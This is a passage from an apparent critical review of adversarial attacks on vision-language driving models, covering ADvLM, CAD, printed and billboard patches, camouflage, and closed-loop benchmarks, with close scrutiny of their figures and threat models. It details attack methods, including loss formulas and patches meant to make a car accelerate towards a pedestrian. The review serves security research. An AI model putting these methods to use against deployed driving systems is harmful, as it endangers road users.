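| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2.47 | 14.06 | 16.97 |
| 3 | 2.01 | 7.65 | 11.01 |
| 5 | 1.81 | 1.67 | 6.62 |

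ADvLM loses 61% of its effect between one wording and five, although the paper says it "consistently maintains high attack effectiveness" in this test. PGD loses 88%, and with five wordings ADvLM does four times as much damage as PGD. This is the best evidence that computing noise against several phrasings helps. It is also evidence that rewording is only partly solved, since the 6.62-point drop is just 12% of DriveLM's undisturbed score.

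The set of five wordings may not have included the earlier three. ADvLM's effects add up to 33.03 points over three wordings (three times 11.01) and 33.10 over five. If the five included the earlier three, ADvLM's noise worked on some wordings but had almost no effect under the two new ones. But the same calculation implies that PGD's noise raised DriveLM's score by about 7 points under each new wording, which is hard to believe.

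The paper doesn't specify whether the test wordings were among those ADvLM used to compute the noise. If they were, the test can't show how well the attack would work with a phrase that a driver makes up on the spot.

Another experiment varied the number of wordings used to compute the noise. Zhang and colleagues report that DriveLM's Final Score fell from 57.14 with one wording to 52.38 with three and 50.0 with five. These must be accuracy figures, because a Final Score of 57.14 would be higher than the score with no attack, and the three figures match 24, 22 and 21 correct answers out of 42. Dolphins' Final Score fell from 33.99 to 33.03 and then 32.88. They consider three wordings sufficient, but the differences are too small to establish that.

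They also examined DriveLM's attention maps. Without an attack, the maps for different wordings and viewpoints were about 88% similar on both measures. Under ADvLM, this fell to 27% on one measure and 15% on the other. The high similarity without an attack helps explain how one noise pattern can work under several wordings. The drop suggests that the model doesn't fail in the same way each time, so ADvLM again seems to disrupt the model more than control it.

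### Several frames, one model

DriveLM and LMDrive process single images in these tests, so Zhang and colleagues set the number of chosen frames to one for both. The selection rule always starts with the first frame, so it made no further selection for these models. Dolphins, which takes video, was the only model attacked with noise computed on several frames (six). LMDrive's camera view changed as it drove, but the paper doesn't specify whether ADvLM used one noise pattern for the whole drive or computed a new one for each image.

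The evidence for choosing several frames therefore comes from Dolphins, the model where ADvLM's lead over PGD is smallest. That lead comes entirely from one of Dolphins' six tasks, answering open-ended questions, where the score was 17.44 under ADvLM and 22.15 under PGD. On the other five tasks, PGD was slightly stronger, with an average score of 35.9 compared with 36.1 under ADvLM. ADvLM had almost no effect on questions about the time of day, where Dolphins scored 39.36 under attack and 39.71 without it. Zhang and colleagues note that a $\lambda$ of 0.6 works better for that task, but they chose 0.4 by comparing Final Scores on Dolphins. They don't mention using separate scenes for tuning, and tuning on the test scenes could by itself account for a lead of 0.6 points.

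The experiment on the number of frames doesn't settle the question either. Zhang and colleagues report that Dolphins scored lowest with six frames, at 39.54, versus 42.31 with four and 41.67 with eight. But their main white-box result with six frames is 32.99. The 39.54 matches the result for noise transferred from DriveLM, so they may have run this experiment in the transfer setting or copied a number from the wrong table. If all three figures are white-box results, ADvLM with four frames barely affects Dolphins, while plain PGD lowers its score by 9 points.

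The evidence is somewhat better for the artificial changes of viewpoint, which ADvLM used on all three models. Removing them weakened the attack by an average of 2.12 (apparently points).

Bin Jahlan, Alhothali and Alhothali (2026), in *Transferable Spatial Temporal Coherence Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Vision Language Models*, address the same two problems and cite the ADvLM paper for them. They describe their attack as the first to address time in video models for driving. ADvLM uses several frames but treats them as separate images on which the noise must work. The new attack also tries to break the connection between consecutive frames. It first disturbs objects in the most informative frames, then adds noise to moving regions so that consecutive frames look less alike to a public video model. The researchers then use the disturbed video to attack other models.

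On 85 nuScenes scenes, the first stage alone succeeded against Dolphins in 37.6% and both stages together in 47.1%, a gain of eight scenes. For Qwen2.5-VL, a general-purpose model, the rate rose from 64.7% to 96.5%. Some of this gain may come from added noise, because the second stage starts from video that the first has already disturbed. The measure of success is also loose, because a harmless paraphrase can count as a successful attack when only the words in the model's descriptions before and after the attack are compared.

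### Transfer to other models

Zhang and colleagues also computed noise on Dolphins and applied it to DriveLM, and vice versa. In these tests, ADvLM has a clearer lead over PGD in relative terms, but all the effects are smaller. ADvLM lowered DriveLM's Final Score by 13%, from 56.55 to 49.06, while PGD lowered it to 52.10. ADvLM lowered Dolphins' score by 7%, from 42.63 to 39.54, while PGD lowered it to 40.53.

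They then used noise computed on DriveLM to attack four general-purpose VLMs of the time. The table gives each model's Final Score on the driving questions.

| | No attack | PGD | AnyAttack | ADvLM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MiniGPT-4 | 46.23 | 35.47 | 31.93 | 30.52 |
| MMGPT | 45.58 | 41.28 | 39.02 | 37.43 |
| LLaVA | 48.77 | 37.82 | 31.23 | 30.83 |
| GPT-4V | 49.89 | 39.54 | 34.83 | 35.13 |

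GPT-4V's score fell by 14.76 points, or 30%, although the attackers had no access to its parameters. AnyAttack lowered GPT-4V's score slightly more than this attack did, and AttackVLM lowered MiniGPT-4's slightly more. These results are for 2024 models, which developers have since replaced with much more capable ones.

LLaVA lost 17.94 points, more than DriveLM lost in the white-box test. This is surprising because noise usually does the most harm to the model it was computed on. Perhaps general-purpose models perform badly on any heavily disturbed road scene. A test using random noise with the same budget, like the one Dinashi used for lane keeping, would have been a simple check, but the paper's tables don't include one.

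In 2026, Zhang and colleagues, including Aishan Liu, organised a contest that tested how attacks transfer between the same two models. In the first round, 54 teams attacked DriveLM's model by changing six camera images per scene and adding text after the questions. The second round used new scenes and counted results on a hidden second model, later revealed as Dolphins. The first-round winner fell to fifth place, and a team that switched to methods designed for transfer rose from eighteenth to second. The overall winner left the questions unchanged, blurred parts of the images and covered them with visible characters. Small pixel changes may therefore not be the most effective way to attack an unfamiliar model, at least when the rules allow visible changes. The contest used still images, and its organisers suggest video or closed-loop driving for future rounds.

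### The vehicle trial

Zhang and colleagues tested ADvLM outside a simulator on a small autonomous vehicle with a single camera. They gave Dolphins the instruction "go straight", and software turned the model's answers into commands for the vehicle. In daylight, the vehicle left its intended route in 7 of 10 runs with ADvLM and in none of 10 without it.

A difference this large is unlikely to be chance (about 3 in 1,000 by Fisher's exact test), but 7 failures out of 10 are compatible with a true failure rate under attack of anywhere from about 35% to 93%. In two of the seven failures, the vehicle gave a warning and braked within half a second.

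Zhang and colleagues added the noise to the model's input as the vehicle drove, after the camera had captured each image. They conclude that the camera "failed to capture critical road features", but it was working normally. The trial shows that wrong answers from Dolphins can move a real vehicle off its route. It didn't test whether an object on the road could cause those answers, where distance, lighting and viewing angle would change what the camera records. As with the module-wise attack on UniAD, someone with this much access could replace the driving command instead. This weakens the paper's case for image noise as the easier method for an outsider. The trial used only one instruction, so it provides no evidence about rewording.

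*Universal Camouflage Attack on Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Kong, Yu and colleagues, 2025), which Aishan Liu also co-authored, makes a similar criticism, describing ADvLM and similar attacks as "largely confined to the digital level". Its own attack covers the whole surface of another car in the scene with a pattern. It handles rewording by disrupting the image features that Dolphins computes before combining them with the text, rather than by collecting many phrasings, so the exact words should matter less. In tests on rendered images of a car, the pattern caused errors in planning in 78% of cases, in prediction in 56% and in perception in 28%. A random pattern caused none by the same measure.

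## Attacking a driving model without access to it, and later driving tests

ADvLM needs the gradients of a driving VLM, even when it attacks a different one. *Black-Box Adversarial Attack on Vision Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) removed that requirement. Its attack, CAD (Cascading Adversarial Disruption), computes the noise with publicly available general-purpose models.

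The attacker doesn't know the victim model's architecture or parameters and cannot query it, because a car on the road must respond in real time and gives outsiders little access. The attacker may change the images but not the text. Any answer that misdescribes the scene or breaks traffic rules counts as a success, so CAD, like ADvLM, tries to disrupt a model rather than make it give a specific response.

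### How CAD computes its noise

CAD relies mainly on CLIP, a public model that turns images and sentences into vectors, so that an image and a fitting caption point in similar directions. It searches for noise $\delta$ that minimises

$$L = 0.75\,L_{chain} + 0.05\,L_{scene} + 0.75\,L_{diff}$$

The chain term pulls the image $x$ towards a false description $\hat y$:

$$L_{chain} = 1 - \cos\big(E_v(x+\delta),\, E_t(\hat y)\big)$$

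$E_v$ and $E_t$ are CLIP's image and text encoders. GPT-4o writes the description by working backwards from a bad plan, inferring a prediction that would justify the plan and then a perception that would justify the prediction. For a car at a red light, the result might be that the light is green, the cross traffic will wait and the car should drive on. The idea is that a coherent story is more likely than an isolated mistake to persist through all the stages of a model's reasoning.

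The scene term reverses how safe the scene appears. CAD compares the image with two sentences, "A safe driving scenario" and "An unsafe driving scenario", and turns the similarities into probabilities:

$$L_{scene} = \log \frac{p_{original}}{p_{other}}$$

Here $p_{original}$ is the probability, computed from the altered image, of the sentence that better fit the original image. Lowering this term makes a dangerous scene look safe, or a safe one dangerous. The results don't separate these two errors, although the first could cause a crash and the second might only cause needless braking.

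The last term, $L_{diff} = \cos(E_v(x+\delta), E_v(x))$, moves the image's features away from the original.

As the formula is printed, the scene term should hardly matter. Its logarithm reduces to the difference between two cosine similarities. If these are 0.22 and 0.20 and the noise swaps them, the total loss changes by only 0.002, whereas raising the similarity to the false description from 0.2 to 0.3 changes it by 0.075. Yet Wang and colleagues report that removing the scene term weakened the attack by 13.94% on average, compared with 19.66% for the chain term and 15.22% for the difference term. CLIP normally multiplies similarities by about 100 before computing probabilities. If CAD's code does the same, that would explain both the scene term's small weight and its large effect.

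### Results on recorded scenes

CAD takes 160 steps with a budget of 0.1, the same budget as ADvLM. The table gives Final Scores, except for LMDrive, which drove in CARLA. Among the other attacks, AnyAttack was the strongest on average in the open-loop tests.

| | No attack | PGD | ADvLM, transferred | AnyAttack | CAD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dolphins | 44.88 | 41.49 | 38.53 | 38.42 | 34.67 |
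| DriveLM | 53.55 | 49.23 | 49.33 | 48.62 | 46.32 |
| InstructBLIP | 41.69 | 36.94 | 36.31 | 33.53 | 32.34 |
| LLaVA | 45.50 | 45.27 | 44.97 | 39.09 | 36.90 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 30.21 | 29.82 | 30.05 | 28.96 | 26.82 |
| GPT-4o | 47.61 | 45.93 | 45.50 | 39.57 | 33.90 |
| LMDrive, driving score | 49.29 | 47.53 | 46.99 | 46.91 | 39.99 |

CAD did the most damage in every row. PGD noise with the same budget lowered GPT-4o's score by only 1.7 points, while CAD lowered it by 13.7, so the amount of noise alone doesn't explain CAD's effect.

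These figures are hard to reconcile with the ADvLM paper, which reports that transferred PGD noise lowered LLaVA's score by 10.95 points and ADvLM lowered it by 17.94. With the same budget, the drops here are 0.23 and 0.53. The two papers may have used different questions or computed the noise on different models, but a gap this large makes it difficult to say how much better CAD transfers than ADvLM.

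DriveLM's accuracy stayed at 70.00% under CAD. None of the eleven attacks lowered it, and some raised it to 71.43%. These values match 49 and 50 correct answers out of 70, so no attack changed the number of correct answers by more than one. The Match Score, which compares the objects in an answer with those in the reference answer, fell from 38.31 to 19.58 and accounts for more than half of the fall in DriveLM's Final Score. CAD therefore seems to have made DriveLM worse at pointing out objects and at writing answers, without making it choose more wrong options.

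Dolphins' biggest relative drop was also in a task about objects, from 30.24 to 16.67. But scores for single tasks are erratic. For example, FGSM noise raised Dolphins' score on weather questions from 51.14 to 71.59.

The tests also do not fully follow the threat model in two respects. First, Wang and colleagues chose the three weights, and CLIP itself, by comparing scores on Dolphins, which an attacker without queries could not do. Second, they used GPT-4o to write the false descriptions and grade many of the answers, although it was also one of the victim models. An attacker who prompts GPT-4o for a misleading description is already querying that victim, even if its answers to the driving questions stay hidden.

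CLIP may also resemble part of the victim model, Dolphins, which uses a CLIP image encoder according to *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues, 2026). But CAD worked almost as well on Dolphins when it used another public model, BLIP, instead of CLIP (34.74), so a shared encoder can't be the whole explanation.

A perturbation budget of 0.1 is large, and Wang and colleagues also built a dataset, CADA, using smaller budgets. DriveLM scored 48.16 at 0.02, or about 5 of the 255 pixel levels, and 46.96 at 0.08. Most of the damage to DriveLM therefore occurred by 0.02, which is within the usual range for ImageNet attacks. Dolphins' score fell more gradually, to 40.48 at 0.02 and 35.57 at 0.08.

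### LMDrive and the defences

In CARLA, LMDrive's driving score fell by 19% under CAD. Its average route completion fell from 59.32% to 54.59%, and its infraction score from 0.86 to 0.77. The drop in driving score is much larger than the spread over three runs. CAD's lead over the next-best attack, which produced a driving score of 42.92, is less certain because that attack's results varied by about 2 points.

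Wang and colleagues attacked the camera images every 50 frames, but they don't say whether the noise stayed on the frames in between. Each attack also requires 160 optimisation steps and a description from GPT-4o. A simulator can be paused while these are produced, which isn't possible in real traffic.

They then tried several defences. Removing noise from the images with a separate network raised LMDrive's score from 39.99 to 47.47, close to the 49.29 it had without an attack. The same method raised Dolphins' score by 4.9 points and DriveLM's by 0.4. Smoothing the images instead lowered Dolphins' score from 34.67 to 26.05, a drop almost as large as the one the attack had caused. The main text gives no scores for defended models on clean images, and they didn't adapt the attack to the defences.

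One defence used a detector to flag attacked images and replaced each flagged image with the clean original, which a real car would not have. Even so, Dolphins recovered only 0.5 of the 10.2 points it had lost, so the detector must have missed most of the attacks.

### Printed patches on small robots

Wang and colleagues also tested CAD with adversarial patches on two small robots, JetBot and LIMO, on a model road. Dolphins produced commands such as "Keep going straight", and LLaMA, a language model, converted them into wheel speeds and steering angles. The researchers photographed a toy stop sign and a second LIMO used as an obstacle. They computed a patch for each, with no limit on pixel changes, then printed and attached the patches.

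Each robot drove three routes three times with the patches and three times without. A run succeeded if the robot finished the route without a collision.

| | No patch | CAD patch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| JetBot | 7 of 9 | 2 of 9 |
| LIMO | 6 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| Both | 13 of 18 | 2 of 18 |

Fisher's exact test gives a probability of about 5 in 10,000 that chance alone would produce a difference this large, if the runs were independent. Repeated runs on the same route probably weren't fully independent, but the difference is still hard to dismiss as chance.

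The trial shows that the robots drove worse with the patches attached, but not how much of that depended on the pattern CAD computed. A patch covers part of the sign or car, so a blank sheet of the same size might also make it harder to recognise. An unusual pattern might confuse Dolphins even if it had not been optimised. The main text reports no runs with a harmless patch, which could have separated these effects from CAD's.

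One of the paper's two illustrated failures is JetBot driving past the stop sign, but under the stated definition of success, a robot that ignores the sign succeeds if it hits nothing.

### Testing driving VLMs in a closed loop

Later in 2025, members of the group built *Bench2ADVLM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for how well such models drive when their decisions affect what they see next. They tested DriveLM, Dolphins, OmniDrive (which adds 3D perception) and the lightweight EM-VLM4AD.

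These models produce text, which cannot steer a car, so Bench2ADVLM passes their answers to a second, general-purpose model that converts them into steering, throttle and brake values. Zhang and colleagues used LLaMA-3-8B, which accepts only text and receives a description of the images, or LLaVA-1.5-13B, which receives the images directly. The second model either generated the three values freely or chose a combination from a list. Each driving VLM therefore had four versions, and each version drove 220 CARLA routes ten times.

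The success rate in the table below is the share of routes completed without a violation, given as a range across the four versions. The driving scores are averages over those versions, calculated from the paper's results. The last column combines 50 runs on each of the two small robots.

| | Success rate | Driving score, ordinary routes | Driving score, threat scenarios | Robot runs completed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
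| OmniDrive | 5.1–13.0% | 42.4 | 33.4 | 84% |
| DriveLM | 5.0–10.5% | 39.4 | 33.7 | 44% |
| EM-VLM4AD | 5.0–10.0% | 36.4 | 33.7 | 60% |
| Dolphins | 2.7–10.0% | 35.2 | 31.2 | 32% |

Even the best combination failed on 87% of the routes without any attack. This matters for interpreting ADvLM and CAD, because both measure how badly noise harms models that can barely drive when connected to a car in this way.

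But the driving VLMs did not cause all the failures. Dolphins succeeded on 10.00% of routes when LLaMA chose from the list and on 2.73% when LLaVA did. That gap is larger than the one between the best and worst driving VLMs when LLaMA chose (12.99% and 10.00%). The benchmark measures a pair of models, and it's hard to know what the driving VLM contributes without a test of LLaMA or LLaVA driving alone.

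Vague commands account for some of DriveLM's failures. When Zhang and colleagues let it add a speed to its command, such as "with speed = 0.5", its success rate rose from 9.09% to 12.52%. They also switched between LLaMA and LLaVA depending on whether DriveLM detected a threat ahead, which raised the rate from 9.09% to 9.23%, or less than one extra route in 220.

A high comfort score can also be misleading. The least successful version of Dolphins was the smoothest, scoring 68.98 for comfort, compared with 43.54 for the most successful version. The least successful version also drove more slowly.

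The threat scenarios are dangerous traffic situations and don't alter the camera images. In the benchmark, the model under test answers questions about what is happening, what might affect the next few seconds and what it should do. Another VLM combines the answers into a description of a threat, which a scenario generator turns into a CARLA scene.

Zhang and colleagues write that driving scores fell by 26.1% on average in these scenarios, but their table shows an average fall of 14%, and the largest fall among the 16 combinations is 26.0%. They also describe the overall trends as consistent with the ordinary routes, but OmniDrive loses its clear lead. If each model faced scenarios based on its own answers, the comparison may be unfair to OmniDrive, because a model that describes scenes better could lead to more threatening scenarios.

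The robots had to follow a lane without crossing its boundary or hitting anything. They moved for half a second at a time, then took a new picture and sent it to a server. This is closer to a series of small decisions than to continuous driving, so slow models are much less of a problem. The number of runs per route is given as three in the text but ten in the table.

Dolphins completed only 32 of 100 robot runs here, compared with 13 of 18 unattacked runs in the CAD trial, which used the same two types of robot. Both figures may be correct, since the routes and the definition of failure differ. But success evidently depends heavily on the set-up, and a trial as small as CAD's can't provide a general failure rate.

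### Dangerous traffic and a common platform

*Adversarial Generation and Collaborative Evolution of Safety-Critical Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) introduces ScenGE, a more elaborate way to create dangerous traffic scenarios. Jiangfan Liu is the first author, and Aishan Liu is a co-author.

ScenGE gives a language model a description of an ordinary scene, along with relevant traffic rules, driving-test questions and common types of crash. The model adds one dangerous road user, such as a pedestrian who steps out from behind a truck. ScenGE then selects four of ten background vehicles and adjusts their paths to leave the car being tested less room and block its view of the danger. The text describes minimising these vehicles' distance from the car, but the printed formula maximises it, probably because of a misprinted sign.

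In CARLA, three driving agents trained by reinforcement learning collided in an average of 82.0% of ScenGE's scenarios. The headline improvement of 31.96% is the difference, in percentage points, between that rate and the mean for five earlier methods. The best of those, ChatScene, reached 75.1%, 6.9 points below ScenGE.

LMDrive did much better. Its driving score was 87.7 on ordinary routes, 83.7 with one dangerous road user, and 80.4 when the background traffic was adjusted as well. The last two scores varied by about 5 points between runs, so it is unclear whether adjusting the background traffic lowered the score further. LMDrive's undisturbed score in the CAD tests was 49.29, which shows how much these scores depend on the routes.

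The scenarios may also be useful for training. One agent trained on them collided in 3.1% of tests on new routes, compared with 4.3% after training on ChatScene's scenarios. This is adversarial training, like MA2T, but it uses difficult traffic instead of noise.

Liu and colleagues also recreated two scenarios on a closed road with a full-size vehicle, which they don't name for commercial reasons. It reacted too late to a pedestrian in 11 of 15 runs and failed to avoid a scooter during a left turn in 9 of 15. They report no runs with an easier version of either scenario, so it's unknown how much the features that ScenGE added contributed to these failures.

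*MetAdv* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025), a three-page demonstration paper, brings these lines of work together in a platform that combines CARLA with physical vehicles, 23 digital attacks, 10 physical attacks and generated traffic. Its models include UniAD, VAD, LMDrive and Dolphins, and its list of supported vehicles ranges from JetBot to the Tesla Model 3. The platform can also record drivers' brain activity, eye movements and decisions to take over, which could help show whether people notice an attack in time, something the ADvLM paper assumed without testing. *MetAdv* gives no test results, so it is evidence only of what the platform is meant to do.

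### A pattern over a whole car

The Universal Camouflage Attack, whose lead authors are at Sun Yat-sen University, includes a random pattern as a control, which CAD's robot trial lacks. The random pattern caused no driving errors, but Kong and colleagues found that it changed the wording of Dolphins' answers. On a scale where 1 means identical, the answers' similarity to the originals fell to 0.60 with the random pattern and 0.41 with the optimised one. The random pattern therefore changed the wording about two thirds as much as the optimised one did. The success rates of Bin Jahlan and colleagues may be too high, because they count changed words and a pattern can change words without being optimised.

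Computing the optimised pattern requires access to Dolphins' internal features, and Kong and colleagues acknowledge that the attack works mainly in white-box settings.

Their camera positions also limit how well the results apply to driving. The camera was 5 or 10 m from the car, at angles of 22.5°, 45° and 67.5°. The steeper angles resemble the view from a bridge more than the view from another car, and the attack was weakest at 22.5°. Its success rate also fell from 78% at 5 m to 56% at 10 m. At 50 km/h, a car covers 10 m in about 0.7 seconds, so a pattern that works only at this range might take effect too late to change much.

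### Independent attacks in 2026

Fernandez and colleagues, at Clemson University, tested patches in a more realistic position, on advertising panels beside the road. They ran the tests in CARLA on Dolphins, OmniDrive and LeapVAD, a model that lists critical objects before deciding what to do. In one scene, a patch on a bus shelter was meant to make the car accelerate towards a pedestrian. In the other, a patch on a billboard was meant to make it turn right, into a barrier.

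Their attacker has no access to the model's parameters but, unlike CAD's attacker, can query the model. The attack makes small random changes to a patch, checks which ones bring the model's answer closer to the dangerous instruction, and repeats. The paper reports about 6,000 queries per patch. That count seems to leave out the five versions of each image used to simulate different viewing conditions, which would bring it to about 30,000.

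| | Dangerous action, no attack | Dangerous action, patch | Pedestrian mentioned, no attack | Pedestrian mentioned, patch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dolphins | 3.8% | 76.0% | 92.3% | 21.2% |
| OmniDrive | 5.1% | 73.5% | 89.7% | 34.8% |
| LeapVAD | 6.3% | 75.0% | 94.6% | 48.2% |

Fernandez and colleagues don't describe a control with an ordinary advertisement either. But their patches don't cover the pedestrian, and a random pattern is unlikely to produce one particular dangerous instruction in three quarters of frames. Their result is stronger evidence for the effect of an optimised patch than the CAD robot trial, though it comes only from a simulator.

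The paper calls the tests closed-loop but reports the models' recommendations, not crashes. Its frame counts also raise doubts. The billboard is visible from 80 m, which a car at 85 km/h covers in 3.4 seconds, enough for about seven frames at the stated two frames per second. But the paper reports 8 to 12 frames per run and, for LeapVAD, an average of 7.8 consecutive failures.

The paper does not reproduce or cite ADvLM or CAD, but its results are relevant to CAD's assumption that noise computed on one model can work on another. According to Bin Jahlan and colleagues, an April 2026 follow-up by Fernandez and others found that patches transfer strongly between the same three models, especially when the models share a CLIP-based encoder.

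Bin Jahlan and colleagues cite both ADvLM and CAD and quote some of the published figures, but they didn't rerun either attack. Their results on a second dataset weaken the case for attacking the connection between frames, at least for Dolphins. On 800 videos from BDD100K, a collection of recorded drives, the single-frame attack succeeded against Dolphins 46.9% of the time, and 46.2% with the temporal stage added. Against Qwen2.5-VL, adding that stage raised the success rate from 45% to 84.2%. They suggest that training on driving scenes may make Dolphins more resistant. However, Dolphins did worst of all the driving VLMs in Bench2ADVLM, so its resistance to this attack doesn't show that it drives well.

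*PhysPatch* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) sets a patch's position and shape as well as its pattern, and restricts the patch to places where someone could physically put it. Unlike ADvLM and CAD, it targets specific wrong outputs. According to the abstract, it outperforms earlier methods on open, commercial and reasoning models. The abstract contains no performance figures and no mention of ADvLM or CAD.
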